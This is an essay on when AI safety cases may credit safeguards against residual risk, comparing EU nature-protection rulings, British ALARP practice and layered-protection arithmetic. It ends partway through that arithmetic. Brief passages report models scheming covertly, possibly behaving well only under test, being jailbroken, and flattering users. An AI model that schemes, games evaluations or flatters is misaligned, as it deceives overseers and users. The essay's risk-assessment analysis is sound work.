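# Whether AI safety cases must show residual risk to be low before mitigations count

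## What it means to count a mitigation

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have used safety cases for decades. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have taken up the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The developer writes the case before a major decision, typically whether to release a model. A reviewer, ideally independent, examines it, and a board or regulator then decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) puts the burden on the developer, so a system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

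One sketch of a safety case concerns a chatbot open to anyone with a free online account. The developer argues that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, because its abilities stay below certain limits, and offers test results as evidence. Safety researchers call this an inability argument, and it relies little on safeguards.

The decision is harder when a model does have the ability. A model that could help a user build a biological weapon may still be acceptable to release if the developer has trained it to refuse such requests, filtered its outputs, restricted who can use it and set up monitoring. But these protections may not be enough, since they are new and some users will try hard to break them. The dispute is over when a safety case may count such protections, and what proof they need first.

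### The terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), an ISO/IEC guide for people who draft safety standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. For example, a model's working knowledge of how to grow a dangerous pathogen is a hazard. The risk is the probability that someone uses that knowledge to start an outbreak within, say, a year, combined with the number of people the outbreak would kill.

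A mitigation is any measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe. Regulators of plants and workplaces often call it a control, and a mitigation on an AI model or its deployment is called a safeguard. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act, gives examples: cleaning the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. Most of these leave the hazard in place. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens still has the knowledge, and a user may extract it with a clever enough prompt (a jailbreak). ISO/IEC rank safer design ahead of guards and protective devices, and both ahead of instructions to users, because "even well-designed guards and protective devices can fail or be violated". Refusal training and output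 filters look more like guards than like safer design.

Unmitigated risk is the risk a system would pose if its mitigations were absent or failed. Risk managers and auditors usually call it inherent risk. Developers can get some idea of it by testing a version of the model that refuses nothing. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) calls this version the pre-mitigation model. If it gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, the unmitigated risk is serious even if the public version refuses. The term "pre-mitigation" is a little misleading, because developers may train a model to be useful and to refuse in the same process. In that case there may be no earlier version without safeguards, and developers have to build a "helpful-only" model specially for the test.

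What counts as "unmitigated" is partly a choice. Suppose a developer leaves virology papers out of the training data. That lowers the risk, but there may be no unfiltered version of the model for comparison, and the assessor has to decide whether to treat the omission as a mitigation and discount its effect, or as part of the model itself. Older industries have the same difficulty. ISO/IEC remark that designers usually apply safe-design measures by intuition at the preliminary stage, so some hazards pass the first risk evaluation and need no further measures.

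Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigations. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses an example from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They reported that deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Scheming is the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. The risk from the scheming that remains is residual, and the person safety engineers call the risk owner has to decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. The percentages measure how often scheming occurs, not how much harm it causes, so they are only one part of a risk estimate.

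To count a mitigation is to give it credit, and credit is the amount by which an assessor lowers the risk estimate because of the mitigation. An assessor who took the scheming figures at face value would credit the training with reducing scheming more than tenfold. An assessor who suspected that the model had merely learned to behave well during tests would give the same training on the same model less credit, perhaps none.

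An acceptance criterion is the level of residual risk, or the test, that a system must meet before anyone may use it. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat the risk as unacceptable if the model has a 1 in 10 million or greater chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Such figures are common in other industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. It also reports that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable".

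AI developers mostly use capability as a proxy for risk, setting thresholds of ability at which particular safeguards become due. Ziosi and colleagues object that this does not tie the safeguards to any concrete accident, which makes it hard to say how strong they need to be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, found this gap in the second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which named required safeguards for each threshold but gave little justification for thinking that they would bring residual risk below the company's tolerance. In the terms used here, the policy had mitigations and something like a criterion, but did not work out how much credit the mitigations should receive toward meeting it.

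Marginal risk, which is easy to confuse with residual risk, is the risk a system adds to some baseline, such as the world before the model, the company's previous model, or a competitor's. Marginal risk can be close to zero while residual risk is high, if the baseline is already dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when each developer measures its model against the last release, total risk can climb without anyone noticing.

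### Why the literal demand is circular

Residual risk is by definition the risk that remains after mitigations, so a developer has to count the mitigations in order to state it. If a regulator requires the developer to show that residual risk is low before any mitigation counts, the developer cannot literally comply.

The arithmetic makes the problem plain. Write *R* for the unmitigated risk and *k* for the factor by which the assessor believes the mitigations reduce it. Then

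residual risk = *R* / *k*

A ban on counting mitigations sets *k* to 1, which makes residual risk equal to unmitigated risk. The regulator is then requiring the system to be safe without safeguards. Safeguards would be unnecessary for any model that met this requirement and could not help any other model pass. Few nuclear plants would open if regulators judged them as though they had no cooling or containment.

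Someone might deliberately hold that view about AI and argue that only models that are harmless without any mitigations should be on the market. That position is coherent, but it amounts to accepting only inability arguments, and it would be clearer to say so.

### Three rules a person might mean

There are at least three sensible things to mean by the demand.

- The assess-first rule: assess the unmitigated risk before considering any mitigation.
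- The proof rule: give a mitigation no credit until someone has proven its effect.
- The negligible-risk rule: do not deploy unless the risk that remains after mitigations is negligible.

The assess-first rule requires analysts to assess a hazard before they count its controls. The U.S. Department of Energy (2014) applies it in its standard for nuclear facilities other than reactors. For every event that could start an accident, the analyst must first estimate the likelihood and consequences as if there were no preventive or mitigative controls. The standard allows some "initial conditions" where the analyst needs them to define the scenario, which is the virology-papers problem in another setting. Assessing the hazard first shows how much safety depends on the controls. An operator who sees only a low final risk estimate cannot tell whether the hazard is mild or is severe but well controlled,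 and a severe hazard requires much more care when its controls need repair.

The proof rule is about evidence, and auditing already uses a version of it. Auditors distinguish the inherent risk of an error in a company's accounts from the chance that the company's own checks will miss it. The IAASB, the board that sets international auditing standards, holds that if an auditor does not plan to test whether those checks work, the assessed risk of a material misstatement is the same as the inherent risk, however good the checks may be.

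The proof rule would be hard to meet for AI. Ziosi and colleagues call the evidence that AI controls work "severely limited", because many are recent and some have no sustained record in real use. The rule could also be circular if applied strictly, because a new control would get no credit without a record, and the model that would give it a record would never go into use without that credit. Much then depends on whether testing before release can supply the proof, and on how much proof is enough.

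The negligible-risk rule concerns the risk that remains at the end, and it is stricter than a rule that this risk be acceptable. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society, and they allow cost and usefulness to affect that level. They also state that every product carries some residual risk. Under the British nuclear figures, risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million are neither unacceptable nor broadly acceptable. Someone who holds the negligible-risk rule refuses to operate in that range. Refusing is not obviously unreasonable when a catastrophe could kill thousands of people who never agreed to bear the risk, but if the technology also saves lives, refusing gives up that benefit.

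Someone can accept any one of these rules without accepting the others. An engineer can insist on the assess-first rule, then credit the safeguards on professional judgement and accept a residual risk well above negligible. A sceptic about AI safeguards can hold only the proof rule. She could test an output filter before anyone has studied the bare model, since her rule concerns only evidence, and she could let politicians decide how much risk the public should bear. A regulator might require only that the final risk figure be tiny, accept reasonable estimates in calculating it, and let the developer do the analysis in any order.

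Auditing shows that sequence and proof are separate matters. According to the *ISA 315 (Revised 2019) First-Time Implementation Guide*, the revised auditing standard introduced a requirement to assess inherent risk and control risk separately, but did not change the two concepts. The profession therefore already distinguished the two risks before separate assessment became compulsory.

### An invented case

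This example uses an invented model because no real model has trustworthy risk figures. Without safeguards, the model would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Its developer claims that the safeguards cut this a thousandfold, to 1 in a million. The highest acceptable probability is 1 in 100,000 a year. The example holds the size of the catastrophe fixed, so only the probability matters.

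A thousandfold cut in risk means that the safeguards would prevent 999 of every 1,000 catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The developer needs only a hundredfold cut, which would prevent 99 of every 100, to bring the risk from 1 in 1,000 down to the threshold of 1 in 100,000.

| Credit the assessor gives | Resulting risk per year | Against the line of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 100 times too high |
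| Tenfold | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times too high |
| A hundredfold | 1 in 100,000 | exactly on the line |
| A thousandfold, as claimed | 1 in a million | 10 times below it |

The model is the same in every row. Safeguards that prevent nine in ten catastrophes still leave its risk far above the limit. With full credit for the safeguards, the developer's estimate is ten times lower than the limit. The European Commission's code calls for such a safety margin, partly because people may circumvent, deactivate or subvert the mitigations. A tenfold margin may not be enough, however, because the developer's calculation omits the chance that the safeguards do not work at all.

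When a safeguard counts matters as well as how much it counts. Many regimes begin with screening, a quick decision on whether a project needs a full assessment. If the developer may count its safeguards at that stage, it reports a risk of 1 in a million, the model passes, and perhaps nobody outside the company ever examines the claim that the safeguards cut the risk a thousandfold. If the safeguards may count only later, the developer reports 1 in 1,000 at screening and a full assessment follows. That assessment may well approve the model at the same 1 in a million, but only after someone outside the company has examined the claim.

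The three rules give different results for these figures. Under the assess-first rule, the developer writes down 1 in 1,000, then 1 in a million, which satisfies the rule. Under the proof rule, the assessor stays at 1 in 1,000 until the developer has proven the safeguards' effect. The result under the negligible-risk rule depends on what "negligible" means. If it means 1 in 10 million, as in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the model's risk is ten times too high even when every safeguard gets the full credit its developer claims.

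There are three main views on what the decision-maker should do with such a model. The precautionary view, developed most fully in European nature-protection law under the Habitats Directive, is to assess the danger at 1 in 1,000, before counting any protective measure, and to treat remaining doubt about the measures as a reason against release. The safety-case view, familiar from nuclear and chemical engineering, is to credit each safeguard as far as the evidence supports it, so the model passes if the evidence supports a more than hundredfold reduction in risk. The comparative view is to weigh the residual risk against the benefits of release and against alternatives, such as waiting or releasing to fewer people, without using a fixed threshold to decide.

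## The precautionary answer: assess the danger before counting protective measures

European lawyers have argued for more than twenty years about how to apply the precautionary view, mostly in disputes over wind farms, housing estates, fishing boats and manure. They are interpreting Article 6 of the Habitats Directive, a 1992 law under which EU countries protect a network of natural sites called Natura 2000.

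### The steps of Article 6

Article 6(3) covers plans and projects unrelated to managing the protected site. National authorities take them through up to four steps.

1. **Screening.** The authority decides whether the project is likely to have a significant effect on the site, alone or together with other projects. If not, the procedure ends there.
2. **Appropriate assessment.** If a significant effect is likely, the authority studies what the project would do to the site, measured against the site's conservation objectives.
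3. **Authorisation.** The authority may agree to the project only once it has ascertained that the project will not adversely affect the integrity of the site. Where appropriate, it must also hear the public first.
4. **The exception.** Under Article 6(4), a state may go ahead after a negative assessment if there is no alternative and there are "imperative reasons of overriding public interest", which can be social or economic. It must then compensate for the damage and tell the European Commission. For the most valuable habitats and species the grounds are narrower: human health, public safety, major environmental benefits, or other reasons on which the Commission has first given an opinion.

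Much depends on the meaning of "likely". The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's (CJEU) 2004 judgment in *Waddenvereniging and Vogelbeschermingsvereniging*, which lawyers call *Waddenzee*. The Dutch government had licensed a fishermen's cooperative to harvest cockles by machine in the Wadden Sea, a bird protection area. Two conservation groups objected that the machines damaged the seabed and took food from oystercatchers and eider ducks. The government had already closed some areas to the fishery permanently, and in years when food was scarce it reserved 60% of the birds' average food requirement for them. Most of the available studies did not clearly show significant harm.

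The CJEU required the authority to rule out harm. If the conservation groups had needed to prove it, they would probably have lost. At screening, the authority must assume a risk of a significant effect unless it can exclude that risk on objective information. At authorisation, it must be certain that the project will not harm the site, with no reasonable scientific doubt remaining, and must refuse if it still has doubts. The Dutch court had asked whether the absence of obvious doubt was enough, and the CJEU held that it was not. Both tests apply the precautionary principle, under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection.

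The judgment also covers activities that continue for years. The CJEU treated each annual cockle licence as a new project, although the boats had fished the same waters before. If an approved project later proves harmful, Article 6(2) still requires the state to prevent deterioration, even if the authority made no mistake.

### The cable and the pearl mussels

*Waddenzee* left open whether an authority may count protective measures at screening. The question reached the CJEU from Ireland in *People Over Wind and Sweetman* (2018).

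Coillte, a state-owned forestry company, wanted to lay a cable connecting a wind farm to the electricity grid. The works could affect the River Barrow and River Nore, a protected site and the home of the Nore pearl mussel. The mussels live for 70 to 100 years, but the population had not reproduced since 1970. It had fallen from as many as 20,000 adults in 1991 to as few as 300. The cause was silt, which settles on the riverbed and stops young mussels from re-establishing themselves.

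Coillte hired consultants to write a screening report, who found that without protective measures the works could release suspended solids into watercourses along the route. Silt or concrete that reached the mussels would harm them. The consultants then analysed protective measures. Based on their report, a programme manager recommended that Coillte skip the full assessment, citing both the protective measures in the design and the distance between the works and the protected sites.

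Irish regulations treated Coillte as a public authority, so it ruled on that recommendation itself and decided that no full assessment was necessary. It had much to gain from this decision, since it accepted that a full assessment would also have required it to apply for planning permission. The planning board had approved the wind farm in 2013 on condition that no silt or other pollutants entered watercourses, and the Irish High Court noticed that the measures in the screening report were less stringent than that condition.

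The CJEU held, for four reasons, that an authority screening a project may not take account of measures intended to avoid or reduce the project's harmful effects on the site.

Its opening argument is that a developer who needs protective measures to conclude that a significant effect is unlikely has conceded that the effect is likely without them, and a likely effect triggers the full assessment. This argument is less decisive than it looks, because a careful developer may add a measure against an effect that was never likely. One can also argue that a cable laid with silt controls is a different project from one laid without them, and that the authority should screen the project as proposed.

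The other reasons do not depend on that argument. A full and precise analysis of protective measures belongs in the appropriate assessment, where the findings must be complete and leave no reasonable scientific doubt. If developers could rely on the same measures at screening, they could avoid the assessment, and it would lose its purpose. The public could also lose its right to take part in the decision, because that right applies to projects likely to have a significant effect.

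Coillte's conduct illustrates the danger of circumvention. As the developer, it proposed the protective measures and judged them sufficient, although they were weaker than those a planning authority had already imposed nearby. Broadbent and Caine, in *A Fresh Start for Screening under the Habitats Regulations*, suggest that this background influenced the Court. They may be right, but the ruling applies whether or not there is any sign of bad faith.

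### Credit comes later, and only with proof

In *People Over Wind*, the Court postponed credit for mitigations until the full assessment. NatureScot's *The handling of mitigation in Habitats Regulations Appraisal*, guidance from Scotland's nature agency, says the judgment affects only screening and leaves the test at the full assessment unchanged. Coillte could still have received approval by showing in a full assessment that its silt controls would protect the mussels. A rule that residual risk must be low before any mitigation counts would have denied it that chance.

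The full assessment requires a high standard of proof, however. In *Orleans* (2016), a case about expanding the port of Antwerp, the Court held that an assessment must have no gaps and must contain complete, precise and definitive findings. Under the test from *Grace and Sweetman* (2018), quoted in Estates Gazette, an authority may count a protective measure only when it is "sufficiently certain" that the measure will help to avoid harm, guaranteeing beyond all reasonable doubt that the project will not damage the site.

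Several developers failed this test because they offered compensation. In *Briels* (2014), the Dutch government planned to widen a motorway beside protected wet meadows and to create a larger area of the same kind of meadow elsewhere on the site. In *Orleans*, the authorities also planned new habitat to replace what the port would destroy. In both cases, the Court gave no credit for the new habitat at the assessment stage. New habitat does not prevent damage to the existing habitat, and nobody can forecast with confidence how well it will develop.

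*Grace and Sweetman* was a harder case. As Mason Hayes & Curran explain, developers wanted to build a wind farm inside a protection area for the hen harrier, a bird of prey, and included a plan for managing its habitat. According to Mondaq's *European Developments*, the plan would at least maintain the amount of suitable habitat and might increase it. The Court still refused to treat the plan as mitigation. As Dunn and Ashwell explain in *Habitats Directive*, the Court distinguished protective measures, which avoid or reduce harm and belong in the assessment under Article 6(3), from compensatory measures, which make up for harm and belong under the exception in Article 6(4).

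The same distinction is useful for AI. Suppose a developer argues that its model will save more lives through drug discovery than it endangers through misuse. Those benefits may be a good reason to release the model, but they do not make an attack less likely, so they should not lower the estimate of residual risk. A developer who combines benefits and risks in one estimate makes it hard for anyone to see how dangerous the model is.

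In the Dutch nitrogen case, decided in November 2018, farms sought permits at sites where nitrogen pollution already exceeded the level that the habitats could bear, according to Landmark Chambers' *CJEU gives judgment in habitats nitrogen deposition case*. A national programme allowed new emissions partly because other measures were expected to reduce nitrogen later. The Court ruled that an assessment may not take such measures into account if their benefits are not certain when the authority makes the assessment. According to EU Monitor, the Dutch court had specifically asked whether it mattered that nitrogen would be monitored and the programme adjusted if levels fell more slowly than expected. Such adjustments do not make the benefits certain at the time of the assessment.

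NatureScot apply similar thinking at screening. Their guidance excludes any measure the developer will define later, such as a commitment to draw up a monitoring and "adaptive management" plan after approval. AI developers often make similar promises, such as promising to patch jailbreaks as users find them. Under the nitrogen ruling, such a promise would count only if the developer could show before release that the patches would arrive in time and work.

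Article 6 combines all three rules from the previous section. Screening is a form of the assess-first rule, the full assessment applies the proof rule, and the authorisation test comes close to the negligible-risk rule, though the Court has never attached a number to that test. The exception in Article 6(4) lets a government override the result openly, for stated reasons.

### When protection is part of the design

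A ban on counting protective measures at screening needs a definition of a protective measure, which Article 6 does not contain. In *People Over Wind* the Court defined the measures by their purpose, as those "intended to avoid or reduce" harm to the site. This soon caused difficulty, because nearly every modern building has drains, and drains keep dirt out of rivers even when that is not their purpose.

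The CJEU's *Eco Advocacy* (2023) concerned the drainage system for 320 homes that a developer wanted to build at Trim in County Meath, about 100 metres from a stream that feeds the protected River Boyne. Rainwater would pass through a separator that removes contaminants, then collect in underground tanks. The Irish planning board took this system into account at screening and required no full assessment. An environmental group, Eco Advocacy, challenged the decision.

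The CJEU sided with the planning board on this point. If designers include a feature as standard in all projects of the same type, and not to protect the site in question, the feature does not suggest that the project is likely to harm that site, so the authority may count it at screening. Planning rules appeared to require such drainage generally, and the county development plan, which had gone through an environmental assessment, required it in this case. The Irish court still had to verify those facts.

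Counting protective measures early did not lower the standard of proof. An authority that skips the full assessment must still explain how it became certain, beyond reasonable scientific doubt, that the project would not significantly affect the site. NatureScot likewise allows standard practice to count at screening only if there is a high degree of certainty that it works.

The purpose test can still produce odd results. If two housing estates installed identical separators, the authority could count one at screening and ignore the other because the designers had different purposes. NatureScot treats a project's location as part of the project even if the developer chose it to avoid a protected site. But it tells authorities to be more cautious about timing restrictions, such as a promise to build outside the breeding season, if the developer added them to protect the site. In *Langton*,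 a 2018 English case about badger culling, the judge counted licence conditions that kept culling away from a protected area or limited it to certain times of year. He thought it went against common sense to imagine culls that nobody had proposed.

Dunn and Ashwell foresaw that developers would give each protective measure a second purpose so that they could call it integral to the design. The *Eco Advocacy* test limits this to some extent, because developers can invent a purpose more easily than they can invent a general requirement in a planning rule.

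### What it costs to wait for credit

English judges had reached the opposite answer before the European Court considered the question. Broadbent, head of legal services at the conservation agency Natural England, and Caine, a law lecturer at Exeter, trace the line of cases. In *Dilly Lane* (2008), which concerned new housing near a bird protection area, Mr Justice Sullivan asked why any developer would take the trouble and expense to design mitigation early if the authority then had to ignore it. He thought it "ludicrous" to separate the homes from their protective measures for screening and then recombine them for the assessment. He believed the Directive was meant to help people make good decisions, not to be "a legal obstacle course". The Court of Appeal agreed with him in *Smyth* (2015), where Lord Justice Sales called the extra stage "disproportionate and unduly burdensome".

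Landmark Chambers report that Mr Justice Dove, in the High Court, held that these cases were no longer good law after *People Over Wind*. But the objections to the rule are about policy as much as law, so they still apply.

The objection about duplicated work is the easiest to answer. Broadbent and Caine expect that officials will mostly do the same work as before, but as part of the appropriate assessment instead of at screening. Where the screening was rigorous, the conclusion should be the same. There is some extra work, because the authority must formally consult the statutory nature body on every appropriate assessment, and the need for an assessment can trigger other procedures. Dunn and Ashwell say the developer's report for an assessment usually takes a lot of time and resources.

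The reply is awkward for supporters of the strict rule, because if a full assessment confirms every rigorous screening decision, the rule helps only where screening was not rigorous. It puts an extra burden on careful developers in order to catch careless ones. That is reasonable where a mistake could wipe out the last 300 mussels of a subspecies, but hard to justify where the likely damage is small and easy to repair.

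EU law makes this distinction. Under the separate directive on environmental impact assessment, which covers large projects generally, developers may describe their mitigation at screening and authorities may rely on it. The same drainage works beside a river can therefore pass one screening because of a protective measure and fail the other. Broadbent and Caine concede that officials will find this hard to explain, since both regimes cover the same ecological effects. The difference makes sense if EU lawmakers wanted stricter scrutiny for a limited set of exceptionally valuable places.

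The effect on incentives could be more serious. A developer who expects a full assessment anyway has less reason to remove a hazard completely at the design stage. Broadbent and Caine worry that measures meant to eliminate an impact will give way to measures that keep it just below the level that would harm the site's integrity. They see no justification for this change, but developers might still make it to save money.

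The 320 homes at Trim illustrate the delay. The planning board granted permission on 27 October 2020, and the High Court dismissed the challenge on 22 November 2023 (Humphreys, 2023, *Eco Advocacy CLG v An Bord Pleanála*). By then, nearly 37 months had passed on a permission that The Irish Times (2023) reported was valid for only five years. The judge set a strict timetable for any appeal because further delay would have put the project at risk.

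The case waited nearly 19 months at the European Court, which had to decide, among other questions, whether drains were a protective measure. Nobody had carried out a full assessment, so the delay can't simply be attributed to one. A developer in doubt could avoid that argument by doing the assessment, which Broadbent and Caine recommend as the safest option. Much of the delay therefore comes from uncertainty about what counts as a protective measure, and a regulator could avoid some of it by defining this in advance.

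The Dutch experience was worse, with permits for farms and building projects stalling after the country's highest administrative court struck down the national nitrogen programme in 2019. The government tried to exempt construction from nitrogen assessment, but a court rejected the exemption (CMS, *Dutch court dismisses exception for the assessment of nitrogen impact*, 2022). This was particularly frustrating for housebuilders, who had no control over how quickly livestock farms cut their emissions.

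Yet the Dutch figures also show the Court was right to be cautious about counting future reductions. Houthoff, a Dutch law firm, reports that two official institutes later found the country would miss its nitrogen targets under the policies of the time, partly because of pollution from abroad. In January 2025, a court in The Hague ordered the government to make the cuts (Frost, 2025, *Dutch government ordered to cut nitrogen emissions by 2030*) and set a €10 million penalty for missing the 2030 target (HSF Kramer, *Netherlands ordered by court to reduce nitrogen emissions by 2030*). Authorities that had counted the promised reductions in advance would have approved pollution on the basis of cuts that did not happen on schedule.

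The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 has begun to change the arrangement for England. Natural England can now draw up an environmental delivery plan for a particular problem, such as nutrient pollution in a river catchment. A developer who pays a levy towards the plan no longer has to assess that problem project by project. Ministers may approve a plan only if they are satisfied that its conservation measures will materially outweigh the damage. Someone must still examine the measures before developers benefit from them, but gains in one place can offset losses in another, which the European Court refused to allow in *Briels*.

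The EU courts' demand for proof had not eased by March 2026. In *An Taisce*, Advocate General Kokott (2026) advised the Court on Ireland's permission for some farmers to spread more manure than the normal limit. The Irish Farmers Journal reports that if the judges follow the opinion, which does not bind them, Ireland will need stringent water-quality assessments for river catchments and sub-catchments, and possibly for individual farms, to show that the permission does no harm.

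### The invented model under Article 6

Suppose a regulator applied the two-stage test to the invented model. The regulator would require a full assessment because the model's unmitigated risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, no matter how good the developer's evidence that mitigations reduce that risk a thousandfold.

The claim is important in the full assessment, where the developer must establish at least the hundredfold reduction needed to reach the limit. Under the *Waddenzee* standard, the assessor must have no reasonable scientific doubt about that reduction. If outside testers keep finding new jailbreaks, the doubt is reasonable and the regulator refuses approval. The developer may then invoke the exception and argue that hospitals urgently need the model. But the exception doesn't apply if there is an alternative, and releasing the model only to hospitals would probably be one.

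The boundary problem would reappear with that alternative. The European Commission's code lists staged access as a mitigation, but under *Langton* and NatureScot's guidance, a release to fifty named hospitals might be the project itself, and the regulator would screen it at that size. Refusal training is a clearer case. It should not count at screening, because developers use it to prevent the harm that the regulator is assessing and its reliability is in doubt. That holds even though most large developers use it and might therefore call it a standard feature, like the drains at Trim.

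Several features of nature protection do not carry over to AI. A Natura 2000 site has a boundary, a list of species and written conservation objectives, so an authority can judge whether an effect is significant for that particular place. A general-purpose model could contribute to harm anywhere and in many ways, so a regulator who had to rule out every serious effect at screening would send nearly every capable model to full assessment. AI regulators would need to name the harms that trigger an assessment, such as help with biological weapons, because they have no site boundary to limit what they must consider.

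Ecologists also know more than AI assessors about how the harm would happen. Silt from a trench runs downhill into a stream, settles on the gravel and starves young mussels of oxygen. An engineer can measure the slope, work out how much water a barrier must hold, and check the stream afterwards. Nobody can yet trace in such detail how a model's training leads to a successful attack, so AI assessors have to rely much more on tests of the model's behaviour.

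The most important difference between AI safeguards and silt controls is that people deliberately try to defeat AI safeguards. Users who want dangerous help from a model will try thousands of prompts, share the ones that work, and change their methods when the developer responds. A superficial check is therefore more likely to miss a serious weakness in AI safeguards than in silt controls, which makes a full examination more valuable. The *Waddenzee* standard is also much harder to meet. A drainage engineer can sometimes remove all reasonable doubt, but a developer facing inventive opponents may never be able to. Applied literally, the standard could then amount to a ban on every model that is dangerous without its safeguards, which is a much stronger policy than postponing credit for safeguards until the full assessment. An AI regulator could keep Article 6's order of steps, giving safeguards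 no credit at screening, but accept a lower standard of proof at the full assessment.

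## The safety-case answer: credit each mitigation as far as the evidence supports it

Safety engineers assume that most useful systems would be dangerous without their protections. The safety of an oil platform depends on whether its gas detectors, valves and lifeboats are good enough, and most of its safety case addresses that question.

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how other industries followed after disasters of their own, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The thinking was that a regulator should set the goal and leave the means to the operator, who knows the plant best. The operator can then rely on whatever mitigations suit the plant, provided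 it can justify the credit it claims for them.

### From hazard to accepted risk

According to Feakins and colleagues, engineers usually identify the hazards, eliminate those they can, reduce the risk from the rest, and then estimate what remains. The risk owner then accepts the remaining risk or pays for more protection. The team records its reasoning and keeps revising it until the system goes out of use.

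None of this requires mathematics. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, describes Pinner Fair, which draws about 50,000 people into the centre of a London suburb. In 1993 inspectors watched workers set up, run and dismantle the rides. The hazards included overcrowding and rides being dismantled while crowds were still there. Simple changes to the layout and organisation could remove some hazards and greatly reduce the risk from others. The inspectors ranked the risks from "very low" to "very high" to decide what to improve first, and a follow-up study in 1994 found significant improvements.

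Habli and colleagues studied an AI system that recommended doses of a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden dose changes can cause serious harm, and the system recommended them in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers retrained the model with a penalty for large changes and information about the relative change in dose, and the rate fell to 8%. On this evidence, a safety case can credit the redesign with a roughly fourfold cut in dangerous recommendations, but someone still has to decide whether 8% is acceptable when the clinicians' rate is 3%.

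That decision may include accepting a new risk created by a mitigation. Developers often train models on human ratings of the models' answers, partly so that the models refuse requests for help with weapons. This training can also make a model more likely to flatter its users. In an example from Feakins and colleagues, the risk owner knowingly accepts the extra flattery in exchange for the protection.

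### How low the risk must be

British law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually call this ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". The test goes back to a 1949 case about a coal miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that the employer had to weigh the risk against the cost, time and trouble of preventing it, and could refuse a precaution only if it could show that these were grossly disproportionate to the risk.

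HSE combines this test with two boundaries. The upper boundary is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them. Above it, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, except in exceptional circumstances. Below 1 in a million per year, for either group, the risk is "broadly acceptable" and inspectors do not usually ask for further reductions. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that could have major chemical accidents, states that a risk between the boundaries is tolerable only if it is ALARP. An operator whose risk is just under the upper boundary must therefore still reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

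Real risks are usually well below the upper boundary. In 1999/2000 the annual risk of death at work in construction was about 1 in 21,000. In the late 1990s the annual risk to the public from gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide was about 1 in 1.5 million.

The ALARP test might work as follows for a plant with 1,000 neighbours, each of whom faces a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of being killed by it. A new valve would halve that risk, preventing an average of 0.01 deaths a year, or 0.2 over twenty years. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, which makes the valve worth £200,000. At £300,000 the valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would still require the operator to buy it because the cost is not grossly more than the benefit. At £5 million the operator could reasonably refuse. The regulator has never fixed the multiple at which a cost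 becomes grossly disproportionate, so it is open to argument whether the operator could refuse at prices in between.

These boundaries apply to one person's chance of death, so they do not transfer directly to the invented AI model, whose limit of 1 in 100,000 applied to the chance of a whole catastrophe. If everyone in Britain faced a "broadly acceptable" risk of 1 in a million, nearly 70 people would die each year. The British guideline for a single accident that kills 50 or more people is 1 in 5,000 a year. Anyone who borrows a number from an older industry needs to check which kind of risk it measures.

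The safety-case approach is also cautious about uncertainty. When HSE staff cannot estimate a risk, they construct credible scenarios, up to the worst possible case, and assume, for example, that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it. They require stricter controls when uncertainty is greater, and they do not treat missing evidence of harm as evidence of safety. The *Waddenzee* standard requires refusal when there is reasonable doubt, whereas the British system usually requires more protection and can still impose a ban where the benefits cannot justify the risk.

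The British guidance is old. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but it said it did not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework.

### How to count several protections

Most plants have several protections against the same accident. Chemical engineers combine the credit for them with a simple method, layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often something goes wrong that could start the accident (the initiating event), then multiply by the probability that each protective layer fails when needed:

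accident frequency = initiating frequency × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × …

Suppose the equipment that controls the filling of a fuel tank fails once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An alarm then tells an operator to stop the pump, and this layer fails 1 time in 10. If the operator does nothing, an automatic valve closes the pipe, and this fails 1 time in 100. The tank overflows only if both layers fail:

0.1 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 a year

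This multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the valve both take their reading from one sensor. If it sticks at "half full", the alarm stays silent and the valve stays open. The cautious approach is to credit only the better layer:

0.1 × 1/100 = 1/1,000 a year

The estimated risk has gone up tenfold, although neither protection has become less reliable. Crediting only the better layer is a safe rule because both layers can never fail together more often than the better one fails alone, but it may overstate the risk. If engineers have good evidence that the shared sensor fails only 1 time in 200, and the other parts fail independently, they can calculate a figure between the two estimates.

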